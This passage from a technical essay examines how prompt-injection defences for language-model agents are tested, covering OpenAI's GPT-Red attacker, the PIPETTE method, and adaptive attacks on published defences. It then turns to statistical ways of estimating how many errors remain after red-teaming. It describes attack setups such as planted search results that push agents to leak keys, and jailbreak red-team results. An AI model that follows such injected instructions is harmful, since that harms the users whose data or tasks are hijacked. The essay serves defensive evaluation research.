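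Refusing the task is a poorer defence against instructions hidden in an email or page than against jailbreaks, because the person who asked for help has done nothing wrong. The agent should ignore the hidden instructions and still use the rest of the email or page. A patch that makes the agent abandon every suspicious task would stop the attacks but make the agent much less useful.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company used to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to find prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its production models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so when it tests those models with GPT-Red, it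 is using an attacker closely related to the one they trained on.

### How the attacker and the defenders trained

Each training exercise gives a defender model an ordinary task, such as a web search, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a key. The attacker may change one search result or a few unimportant files. It can try drafts on the defender and see its responses before submitting a final version. If automated checks find that an attack breaks the rules, it earns no reward. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Both models then learn from the result.

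When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using several defenders that were robust to different attacks worked better, because the attacker then had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

The final GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model.

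### Generalising attackers and generalising defenders

$S(a,m)$ is the share of attacks by attacker $a$ that succeed on model $m$. GPT-Red generalises if $S(\text{GPT-Red},m)$ stays high on models and tasks it didn't train on, while GPT-5.6 generalises if $S(a,\text{GPT-5.6})$ stays low for attackers it didn't train on. Evidence that GPT-Red generalises is not evidence that GPT-5.6 does.

Several results concern only the attacker. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public competition that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

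Part of the gap between GPT-Red and the humans came from practice against the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

The researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Many of these attacks therefore exploit errors that several models share, as did most of the late attacks on Redwood's classifier. But a replay on older models can't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist a different attacker.

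### GPT-5.6's results, from familiar attacks to unfamiliar attackers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, which differ in how much they share with its training.

| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of recorded attacks | GPT-Red | these attacks | withstood over 50% |
| Reserved datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | GPT-Red | the tasks | withstood over 50%, and up to 89% across this test and the one above |
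| Competition scenarios, attacked live | GPT-Red | the scenarios | under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Recorded attacks from the competition | people | the attackers and the scenarios | no attack succeeded |

The first test is harder than an ordinary split of the data. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the stronger attacks, which is evidence that the training carried over to them. But GPT-Red wrote both halves, so the model could have learned that attacker's habits, as in the offensive-language studies.

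The second test gives better evidence that the training carried over to new tasks, though it used the same attacker. GPT-5.6 had no injection training on agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs, but it still withstood most of the attacks there.

In the third test, GPT-Red could adapt because it practised on GPT-5.6 before submitting each attack. It succeeded less often against each newer model, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. But this comparison favours GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had trained against GPT-5.5 and not against the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, the attacker that almost never beat the vision transformer usually won after training against it. GPT-Red's practice within a single exercise is a weaker kind of adaptation than such training.

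It would also be a mistake to set the figure of under 4% beside the 84% for GPT-5.1. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the paper describes the newer figure as an average across attempts. The Decoder puts it at about 3.8%. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.038)^{20}\approx 54\%.$$

If the successes all came from a few vulnerable scenarios, more attempts would add much less. The average alone can't distinguish these cases. Wallace and colleagues add that real attackers would succeed less often, because the test left out the other protections around the model.

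Only the fourth test used indirect injections by attackers other than OpenAI's own programs. GPT-5.6 withstood every attack that people had written for the competition, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is the best evidence that the defence works against attacks unlike GPT-Red's, and the 13% success rate against GPT-5.1 provides a rough baseline. But the test replayed old attacks, and the people who wrote them never saw how GPT-5.6 responded. It therefore doesn't measure how well the model would withstand people who had a few days to practise on it.

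### Direct injections and the missing comparison

The direct-injection tests compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from strong automated attackers. On one family of attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also did better on the other five sets. Most of the attacks in these sets came from OpenAI's own attackers. The exception is Tensor Trust, a set of attacks at least two years old from an online game in which people attacked each other's prompts.

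The choice of target model may have widened the gap. At least some of these attacks came from a program trained to break GPT-5, which is probably more similar to GPT-5.1 than to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in much more than their training against injections.

Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On the hardest direct test, it failed about a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Capability and needless refusals stayed about the same, so GPT-5.6 did not become robust merely by doing less. But the choice of test matters a lot, since failure rates were 0.05% against the training attacker and up to nearly half on its strongest recorded attacks.

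A smaller experiment gives better evidence about cause. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a small GPT-5 model as defenders, each against one of three attackers: an untrained one, an untrained one that could test draft attacks on the defender, and one that kept training alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker was the most robust to held-out direct injections. Most of the attacks in those tests came from trained attackers, so the tests may have favoured a defender that had trained against one.

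OpenAI could test the larger claim by training a new attacker from a different starting model and running it against two versions of GPT-5.6, one trained with GPT-Red's attacks and one without. Attackers trained from scratch served a similar purpose in Go. The new attacker would need time to train against each version, or its results would have the same problem as GPT-Red's.

The paper says that GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and injections in images. The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 are therefore consistent with these results, and they show that a model can be robust to one kind of attack but vulnerable to another.

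### More successful attacks, but not a more robust model

OpenAI's experience with a single defender suggests that an attacker can find many successful attacks with little variety among them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this lack of variety affects the patch. They compared two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn to write injections by trial and error.

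Each program attacked a model on 560 task pairs from the AgentDyn benchmark. A pair consists of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The researchers then trained the model on the successful attacks and tested it on 40 pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attack methods not used in the training. One method uses prewritten text. The other two search for a working attack, with up to about 250 attempts per pair.

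He and colleagues also built an attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which earns extra reward for new strategies. They patched each model in two ways: by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing its task without obeying the attacker, and by imitation, in which the model copies the actions it took when there was no attack. The table shows the share of training pairs that each attacker broke at least once, the number of successful attacks it collected, and the highest success rate among the three test methods after the patch.

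| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Training pairs broken | 33% | 69% | 71% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Worst test result, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Worst test result, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Training pairs broken | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Successful attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
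| Worst test result, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Worst test result, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more training pairs than RL-Hammer on both models, but patching with its attacks produced the less robust model in three of the four comparisons. He et al. conclude that an attacker's success in training does not guarantee a better patch.

That conclusion seems right, but the table is weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training. With 40 test pairs, each pair counts for 2.5 points, so three of the four differences are only one or two pairs. The fourth, for Qwen with reinforcement learning, is 19 pairs against 11, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. On Llama, the two programs had nearly the same success in training, so those rows hardly test the question.

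After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed 15% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 40%. This drop may partly explain the low attack success rates, since a model that finishes fewer tasks for its user may also finish fewer for an attacker.

### Measuring variety

PIPETTE-Red's extra reward depends on an estimate of how new each attack is. One language model describes, in general terms, the strategy behind each successful attack. A mathematical procedure condenses these descriptions into 32 recurring strategies, and another language model grades how completely the most relevant ones explain a new attack. If $E$ is that grade on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, the extra reward is

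$$s(1-E).$$

The attacker gets almost no reward for a successful attack that only rewords an old strategy, or for a new strategy that fails. The researchers rebuild the list every 25 training steps, so the attacker can't keep collecting the reward for one discovery. This counters the incentive, described by Bansal and Weld, to stay in one blind spot.

He and colleagues then measured how well each attacker's strategies explained the prewritten attacks in the test. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. On Llama, the scores were about 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's score stopped rising early or drifted downward, even though its attacks kept succeeding.

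These scores fit the idea that training on more varied attacks makes a better patch, but PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks. The larger number alone probably doesn't explain its results. On Qwen, it collected only 16% more attacks than PISmith, yet its worst test result was less than half as high as PISmith's after reinforcement learning and a fifth as high after imitation. Training on random samples of equal size from each attacker's attacks would better separate the effects of variety and number. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgments. He and colleagues also don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

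### Testing the complete method

The complete method, PIPETTE, combines these attacks with more elaborate training for the defender, which learns to check what it has just read for instructions and receives feedback on individual words instead of only on the outcome. The table shows how often the two search methods succeeded on the same 40 pairs. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also retrain the model.

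| Model and defence | First search method | Second search method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

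The same programs attacked each model with and without the defence, so these results show how much it helped against those programs. On GPT-OSS, the number of broken pairs fell from 37 to 4, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Llama's results are less informative because the searches rarely succeeded even without the defence. PIPETTE kept the models' performance on ordinary tasks close to its original level, although Qwen3.6-27B completed somewhat fewer user tasks under attack.

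The test is not fully independent of the training, because the two benchmarks overlap. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and they share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. Some of the attackers' goals are also similar, though no task appears in both. He and colleagues also used some of AgentDojo's weaker built-in attacks at the start of training, but left those out of the test. PIPETTE may therefore have had an advantage over defences trained on less similar material.

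He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs from those on which prewritten attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed on AgentDojo as a whole. This selection would exaggerate a before-and-after comparison for Qwen3-4B, but it should distort the table above less, because the table contains only other models.

The attackers were also fairly weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, using standard prompts that were not tailored to how PIPETTE works. The researchers made only one pass and never trained a new attacker against the finished models, so they could have missed errors that the patch created.

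### Outside attackers and the undefended baseline

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original tests had reported rates near zero. Many errors therefore remained after the defences' own developers had found almost none. The results don't show how much each defence helped, which would require running the same attacks on the same models without the defences. Nasr and colleagues make such comparisons only in passing, since they aimed to test whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was to break them.

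Even with that baseline, the final success rates might not show a change in attack effort. An attacker could succeed on 95% of tasks with or without a defence, but need 10 attempts without it and 1,000 with it. Outside attackers would therefore have to record how their success rate changes with the number of attempts.

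## OpenBSD's vulnerabilities, and estimating how many errors remain

A successful attack shows that a patched system still contains an error, but not how many more there are. Software security researchers have argued since 2004 about a similar question, whether the number of security flaws left in software falls as people report them and developers fix them. Their records cover decades, and statisticians have ways to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. These methods are harder to apply to trained models because it is unclear what counts as one error.

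### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005), Rescorla doubted that fixing flaws shrinks the supply of those left to find. If the supply were shrinking, people should find fewer new flaws in a given release as it ages. He examined the flaws listed in a public database for Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). The fitted line sloped downward for three of the four, but chance could explain each decline.

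He also fitted a model in which people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number left. If a release starts with $N$ flaws and people find each remaining one at a constant rate $b$, the number of new reports per month at age $t$ is

$$N\,b\,e^{-bt}.$$

A steeper decline in reports means that fewer flaws remain. If reports don't decline at all, the model gives no upper limit on $N$. When Rescorla pooled all his data, in a way that he thought exaggerated the decline, it still took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws. But his failure to find a clear decline is only weak evidence that there was none, because a decline could easily go undetected in 39 or 51 reports spread over about three years.

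Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), looked for a decline where it seemed most likely, in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. Its complete history of code changes is public, so they could work out when each flaw entered the code. They followed 15 releases, from version 2.3 in May 1998 to version 3.7, and collected 140 flaws reported by November 2005. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. Similarly, 61% of the lines in version 3.7 hadn't changed since version 2.3.

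No newly introduced flaws can join those 87, so they are a good test of whether the number left to find falls. Their median lifetime after the release of version 2.3 was at least 2.6 years, and it will rise if people find more flaws of this kind. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. If the underlying rate had been constant, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

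Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models of how reports decline, and only one fitted and predicted the data acceptably. Using that model, they estimated that people had reported about 68% of the flaws in version 2.3 and that roughly 40 remained undiscovered. This estimate depends on the decline following the same curve after the data ends. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had found an earlier and faster decline with a smaller data set, but according to a note now on that paper, readers should use the later analysis.

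Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020 and 263 flaws. For each month, they counted the flaws that were in the code but that developers fixed only later. The number per million lines of code fell overall, although newly written code did not become steadily safer. Part of the fall occurs because later flaws had less time to be found. A flaw that was in the code in 2000 had 20 years to come to light, while one from 2019 had only one year. A tenth of the flaws lasted more than seven years, so the counts for recent releases will probably rise, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

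### Fewer flaws, or less searching?

Reports can also fall because people search less. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the hours that people spent searching in the two halves of the OpenBSD study, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the number of flaws they found per hour. The ratio of reports is then

$$\frac{28}{58}=\frac{E_2}{E_1}\cdot\frac{y_2}{y_1}\approx 0.48.$$

Flaws became about twice as hard to find if effort stayed the same, about four times as hard if it doubled, and no harder if it halved. The searchers' skill has the same effect as their hours. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how well. Rescorla had the same problem, since his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which he was also trying to explain.

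Ozment and Schechter's counts of the flaws that developers repaired after each release allow a partial check.

| | After the first eight releases | After the last seven |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws already in version 2.3 | 58 | 29 |
| Flaws introduced later | 22 | 31 |

People evidently didn't lose interest in OpenBSD altogether, because they found more flaws in the newer code. But there was also more newer code to search, and if people moved on to it from the old code, reports of old flaws would have fallen even if those flaws were no harder to find.

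Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people submitting fixes for Mozilla and the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean the number of fixes depends on how many people are available, or that more flaws need more people to fix them.

Redwood Research avoided this problem by timing its contractors. Ozment and Schechter suggest that the cost of finding a new flaw may be a more useful measure than the rate of reports.

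### Estimating the total from two teams' overlap

A developer can estimate how many errors remain by comparing what two teams find independently, without knowing how hard either team searched. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose team one finds 40 errors in a model, team two finds 30, and 12 of them are the same. Team two found 12 of team one's 40 errors, or 30%. If team one's errors are typical, team two also found about 30% of all the errors. Its 30 errors are therefore about 30% of the total, which must be about 100. In general, if the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors and share $m$, the estimated total is

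$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100.$$

Together the teams know of $40+30-12=58$ errors, so about 42 remain unknown. The estimate doesn't depend on how much effort each team puts in, because a team that works longer finds more errors and also more of the other team's errors.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. Even if the true total is 100, chance would shift the overlap by three or more errors about a quarter of the time. An overlap of 9 would give an estimated total of 133, and an overlap of 15 would give 80.

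A more serious problem is that some errors are easier to find than others. Rescorla's model assumed that people were equally likely to find any of the remaining flaws next. A reader on a mailing list objected to a related claim, saying that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often people independently rediscover bugs was an open question.

To see how this affects the estimate, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be each team's average chance of finding an error. Let $c$ be the covariance of the two teams' chances across errors, which is positive if the errors that are easy for one team also tend to be easy for the other. With $N$ errors in total, we should expect about $N(\bar p_1\bar p_2+c)$ shared errors, so

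$$\hat N\approx N\,\frac{\bar p_1\bar p_2}{\bar p_1\bar p_2+c}.$$

The estimate is too low if $c$ is positive and too high if $c$ is negative. The table shows three models that each contain 100 errors.

| The 100 errors | Team one finds | Team two finds | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard for a given team | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| 20 that each team has a 90% chance of finding, 80 with a 10% chance | 26 | 26 | 17 | 40 |
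| 50 in each team's speciality, with a 50% chance inside it and 10% outside | 30 | 30 | 5 | 180 |

In the second row, the teams have found 35 errors and would estimate that about 5 remain, when 65 do. In the third row, they have found 55 and would estimate that 125 remain, when 45 do. Two teams can't tell from their data which of these situations they are in. A third team would help somewhat, because each pair of teams gives its own estimate, and large disagreements between the estimates would reveal a problem. But if all three teams had similar habits, their estimates could agree and still be far too low. Errors that no team would think to look for, such as hate speech written with emoji in the earlier study, don't affect the estimate.

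Both teams must attack the same unpatched version, and team two must not know what team one found. If the developer patches team one's errors before team two starts, the teams share fewer errors, and the estimated total rises as the patch fixes more of them. Suppose the patch fixes 9 of the 12 errors that both teams would have found, and no others that team two would find. Team two then finds 21 errors instead of 30, only 3 of them shared, and the estimate rises from 100 to 280. If the patch fixes all 12, the teams share no errors and the formula divides by zero.

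For the same reason, the public record of OpenBSD flaws doesn't help much with this estimate. Once developers have fixed a flaw, nobody can find it again in the current version. A developer who wants an overlap estimate therefore has to plan for it before patching. The developer can then also test the patch on the 18 errors that only team two found.

### The chance that the next finding is new

With only one team, a developer can still estimate how likely that team is to find something new. Suppose the team has sorted 200 findings into kinds, and 14 of those kinds have appeared only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is $14/200$, or 7%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes during the Second World War.

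To see why this works, we can compare each of the 200 findings with the other 199. Only 14 are of a kind that doesn't appear among the others, so a randomly chosen finding would have been new to the rest 7% of the time. The next finding should be of a new kind about as often.

This is a probability and not a count. A 7% chance could come from one fairly common kind that the team happened to miss or from a thousand rare ones. Another formula, Chao1, estimates the number of kinds still missing from the number seen once, $f_1$, and the number seen twice, $f_2$. In a large sample it is about

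$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

If the team had seen 7 kinds exactly twice, the formula would give $14^2/(2\times7)=14$ missing kinds. Treating this as a minimum is safer, because the sample may contain no evidence of very rare kinds.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies both formulas to *fuzzing*, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs and runs another program on them to find crashes. Böhme treats each input as an animal an ecologist has caught, and the input's path through the code as the animal's species. In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a widely used image-reading library. The table includes estimated totals for the first two times, calculated from his published counts.

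| | 12 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 | 5,392 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 | not published |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million | not published |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

AFL found no crashes during the week. The chance of finding a new path sets an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash, provided that every new crash would count as a new path. A developer can therefore estimate the risk of a crash even when the search found none.

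The estimated totals were less reliable. After 24 hours, the formula implied that about 107 paths were still missing, but AFL found about 300 more by the end of the week.

### Searchers who adapt

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each input is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Böhme adds that the results cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. For a red team, the 7% is therefore the chance that this team finds a new kind next if it keeps working the same way. A fresh red team could have a much higher chance.

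AFL violates the first assumption, because it keeps inputs that reach new paths and makes variations of them. Ten minutes into Böhme's example, his method predicted that AFL would have run 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains that the chance of finding a particular error rises as a fuzzer like AFL learns. The standard estimates of the remaining risk are therefore much too low. An engineer who uses them to decide when to stop might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

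Human attackers adapt too. The team Surge AI supplied to Redwood would try many variations of a tactic once it worked. Suppose the team with 200 findings discovers such a tactic and uses it to produce 200 more. If 14 findings are still of kinds seen only once, the estimate falls from 7% to 3.5%, although the team has explored almost nothing new. If the developer then patches that tactic, the team will have to try something else, and its chance of finding a new kind may rise sharply.

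The estimate can also be too high when reaching one piece of code leads to many others. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th run enters an unexplored part of a program and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives a "probability" of more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are 3 such runs, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth as large.

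The same correction matters for jailbreaks. If one universal jailbreak gets answers to ten forbidden questions and a team logs them as ten new kinds of error, a single discovery will look like ten. The team can avoid this by counting attacks that revealed something new instead of counting answers.

### What counts as one error

All these estimates need a rule for when two findings are the same. Ozment and Schechter found this the hardest distinction to make, even with ordinary software. They counted closely related flaws as one if people found them within a few days of each other. When an outside supplier fixed several secret flaws in one update, they also counted that update as one flaw. They warn that this may make OpenBSD look more secure than it is. Shi and colleagues likewise counted five flaws as one when a single patch had fixed them all, although each had its own entry in a public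 database.

Errors are harder to count in a trained model than in software, where people can point to the faulty lines of code. A model's errors are regions of inputs, and there is no agreed way to tell where one region ends and the next begins. The cyclic attacks on KataGo looked to people like one weakness but behaved like many when developers tried to fix them.

Suppose the two teams' errors in the overlap example are jailbreak prompts. If only identical prompts count as the same error, the teams will probably share none, and the estimate has no upper limit. If the developer instead groups prompts by tactic, team one's 40 errors might fall into 10 groups and team two's 30 into 9, with 6 groups shared. The estimated total is then $10\times9/6=15$ groups, of which the teams have found 13. The same attacks now cover 87% of the estimated total, up from 58% under the overlap example's original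 counting rule.

The Good–Turing estimate is just as sensitive to how findings are grouped. The estimated chance that the next finding is a new kind is 100% if all 200 findings count as different kinds, and zero if they all count as one. A developer who chooses the grouping rule after seeing the findings can get almost any answer in between. Automatic grouping, like PIPETTE's 32 strategies for prompt injection, at least applies one rule consistently, but a different number of groups would give a different estimate.

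For judging patches, the most relevant rule would be to treat two errors as the same if fixing one also fixes the other. A developer could retrain the model on one error and check whether the second disappears. But the result could depend on the training method, the number of examples and the random seed. Training on error A might also fix error B, but not the reverse. Testing every pair among 58 errors in both directions would take 58 training runs, one for each error, plus repeats to allow for chance.

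Retraining also makes an earlier error estimate harder to use. Fixing a line of code usually removes one flaw and leaves most others in place, so subtracting the fixed flaws from the estimated total gives a reasonable idea of how many remain. Retraining on 58 known errors might also fix 30 of the 42 unknown ones, or none, and might create 20 new ones, like the missed threats in the German hate-speech study. An estimate for the unpatched model therefore doesn't apply to the patched one, and the developer needs a new estimate from new attacks.

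## How each protocol overstates or understates the remaining errors

The result of new attacks on a patched model depends on who the attackers are, what they already know and how the developer counts their successes. The table compares six protocols.

| Protocol | What it measures | What makes the remaining errors look too few | What makes them look too many | A case that shows the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
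| Replay test | Whether the patch stops the attacks behind it | The model resists those attacks but not variants | Some recorded attacks were never real failures | The original attacker won no games against the retrained KataGo, but won 47% after further training |
| Same attackers again | How the people who found the original errors do against the patched model | They keep to tactics that the patch covers | They have become more skilled | Hate-speech annotators fooled the model half as often after three patches, but emoji entries fooled a later model over 60% of the time |
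| Held-out attackers | Whether the patch stops attackers whose work played no part in it | They share other attackers' habits | They write harder attacks than the others | Two rounds of training gained BERT 23 points on unseen annotators' examples, but under 5 on the next round |
| Later round | Whether the patch stops errors that people find afterwards | Attackers tire or run out of ideas | Attackers chose examples that fool the patched model | Earlier rounds seemed to cost the attacked model 2 points on ANLI's last round, but gained another model nearly 5 |
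| Fresh red team | Whether the patch stops people with other habits | Newcomers lack the skill, time or tools of real attackers | They have more skill or access than the old team had | Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but outside experts with automated tools did |
| Attack effort | How much work the next failure takes | The patch removed only the easiest errors | Attackers have become faster, or trivial failures count | An expert broke one system in 10 minutes with a public jailbreak, and a newer system in over 7 hours with a new one |

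Attack effort is a measure, so a developer can use it with any protocol in which someone searches for new failures, but not with a replay test, where nobody does.

Many of the causes in the "too many" column, such as a skilled team or a lenient judge, affect the old and new versions of a model alike, so they largely cancel if the developer tests both versions the same way and compares the results. The old team's habits and target-model selection don't cancel, because they affect one version more than the other.

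### Failures per hour

If a team finds $k$ failures in $T$ hours, the estimated rate is $k/T$ per hour. Six failures in 300 hours give an estimate of one per 50 hours. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about one per 136 hours to one per 23 hours.

A team needs to find many failures before it can tell whether one version is more robust than another. If it spends equal time on each and finds 16 failures in the old version and 8 in the new one, two equally robust versions would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With 50 failures and 25, the chance is about 0.5%. Because precision depends on the number of failures, a robust model takes longer to test to the same precision than a weak one.

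A team that finds nothing still learns something about the rate. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

If a red team searches for 300 hours and finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the same team, searching the same way, would find failures at a rate below one per 100 hours. This bound doesn't apply to another team or to the same team with a better tool.

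*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the same rule to surgery. If a surgeon reports no complications in $n$ operations, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

The bound can mislead when it is compared with another version's estimated rate. Suppose a team finds two failures in 300 hours with the old version and none in 300 hours with the new one. The old version's estimated rate is one per 150 hours, while the new version's upper bound is one per 100. Someone comparing these figures would conclude that the patch had made the model worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this kind of incoherence in comparisons between interventions. Comparing the counts avoids the problem. Two failures against none is weak evidence of improvement, because if the versions were equally robust, there would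 be a one-in-four chance that both failures were in the old one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, look at clean hours in another way. They ask what an observer who started with no view about the failure rate should expect next. After $T$ clean hours, the chance that the next $t$ hours are also clean is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

After 300 hours of attack without a success, the chance that the next 300 also produce none is therefore only 1 in 2. If the public spent 3,000 hours attacking the model with the same skill as the team, the chance that nobody succeeded would be 1 in 11. A popular model can easily attract more hours of attack than its developer can pay for, so even a long test without a success is limited evidence about what will happen after release.

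An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini show that most of that optimism would have to come from those reasons rather than from testing. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours has to believe roughly that before the test starts.

### When the rate is not constant

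These calculations assume that every hour of attack is equally likely to produce a failure, but a human attacker's chance of success changes over time. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attacker goes through three phases: learning, standard attacks and innovative attacks. They expected success to be much more likely in the standard phase than in the other two. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted a constant rate.

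If they are right, hours that attackers spend learning shouldn't count towards the bound. Suppose thirty people each attack a model for ten hours without success, but each needs the first eight hours to learn the task. Only 60 of the 300 hours tested the model properly. The upper bound is then one failure per 20 hours instead of one per 100.

Fatigue also adds hours in which attackers find no errors but test very little. A developer can check for fatigue by having some people attack the unpatched model throughout, as in the twenty-round study.

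A team that runs out of standard attacks may find no failures for a long time, then discover a new tactic and produce twenty failures in a day. Because those twenty came from one discovery, they contain much less information than twenty failures found independently. The usual confidence interval treats them as independent, so it is too narrow.

The rule for when to stop matters too. If a team works until it has found $k$ failures, for $k$ of at least 2, the estimated rate is too high on average:

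$$\text{average of }\frac{k}{T}=\frac{k}{k-1}\,\lambda.$$

If a red team stops once it has found $k$ failures, dividing $k$ by the length of the search, $T$, overstates the failure rate. On average, the estimate is 25% too high with a quota of five failures and double the true rate with a quota of two, because a lucky team stops early and its short search gives a very high rate. Using $(k-1)/T$ instead removes the bias.

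Leaving out attackers who give up causes a larger error. Suppose ten people each have up to 20 hours. Four succeed after an average of 8 hours, and six fail after using all 20. The group spent 152 hours in total, or 38 hours per success. The 27 hours per universal jailbreak that Anthropic's red-teamers reported is an average over successes, so it leaves out the time spent by people who tried and failed.

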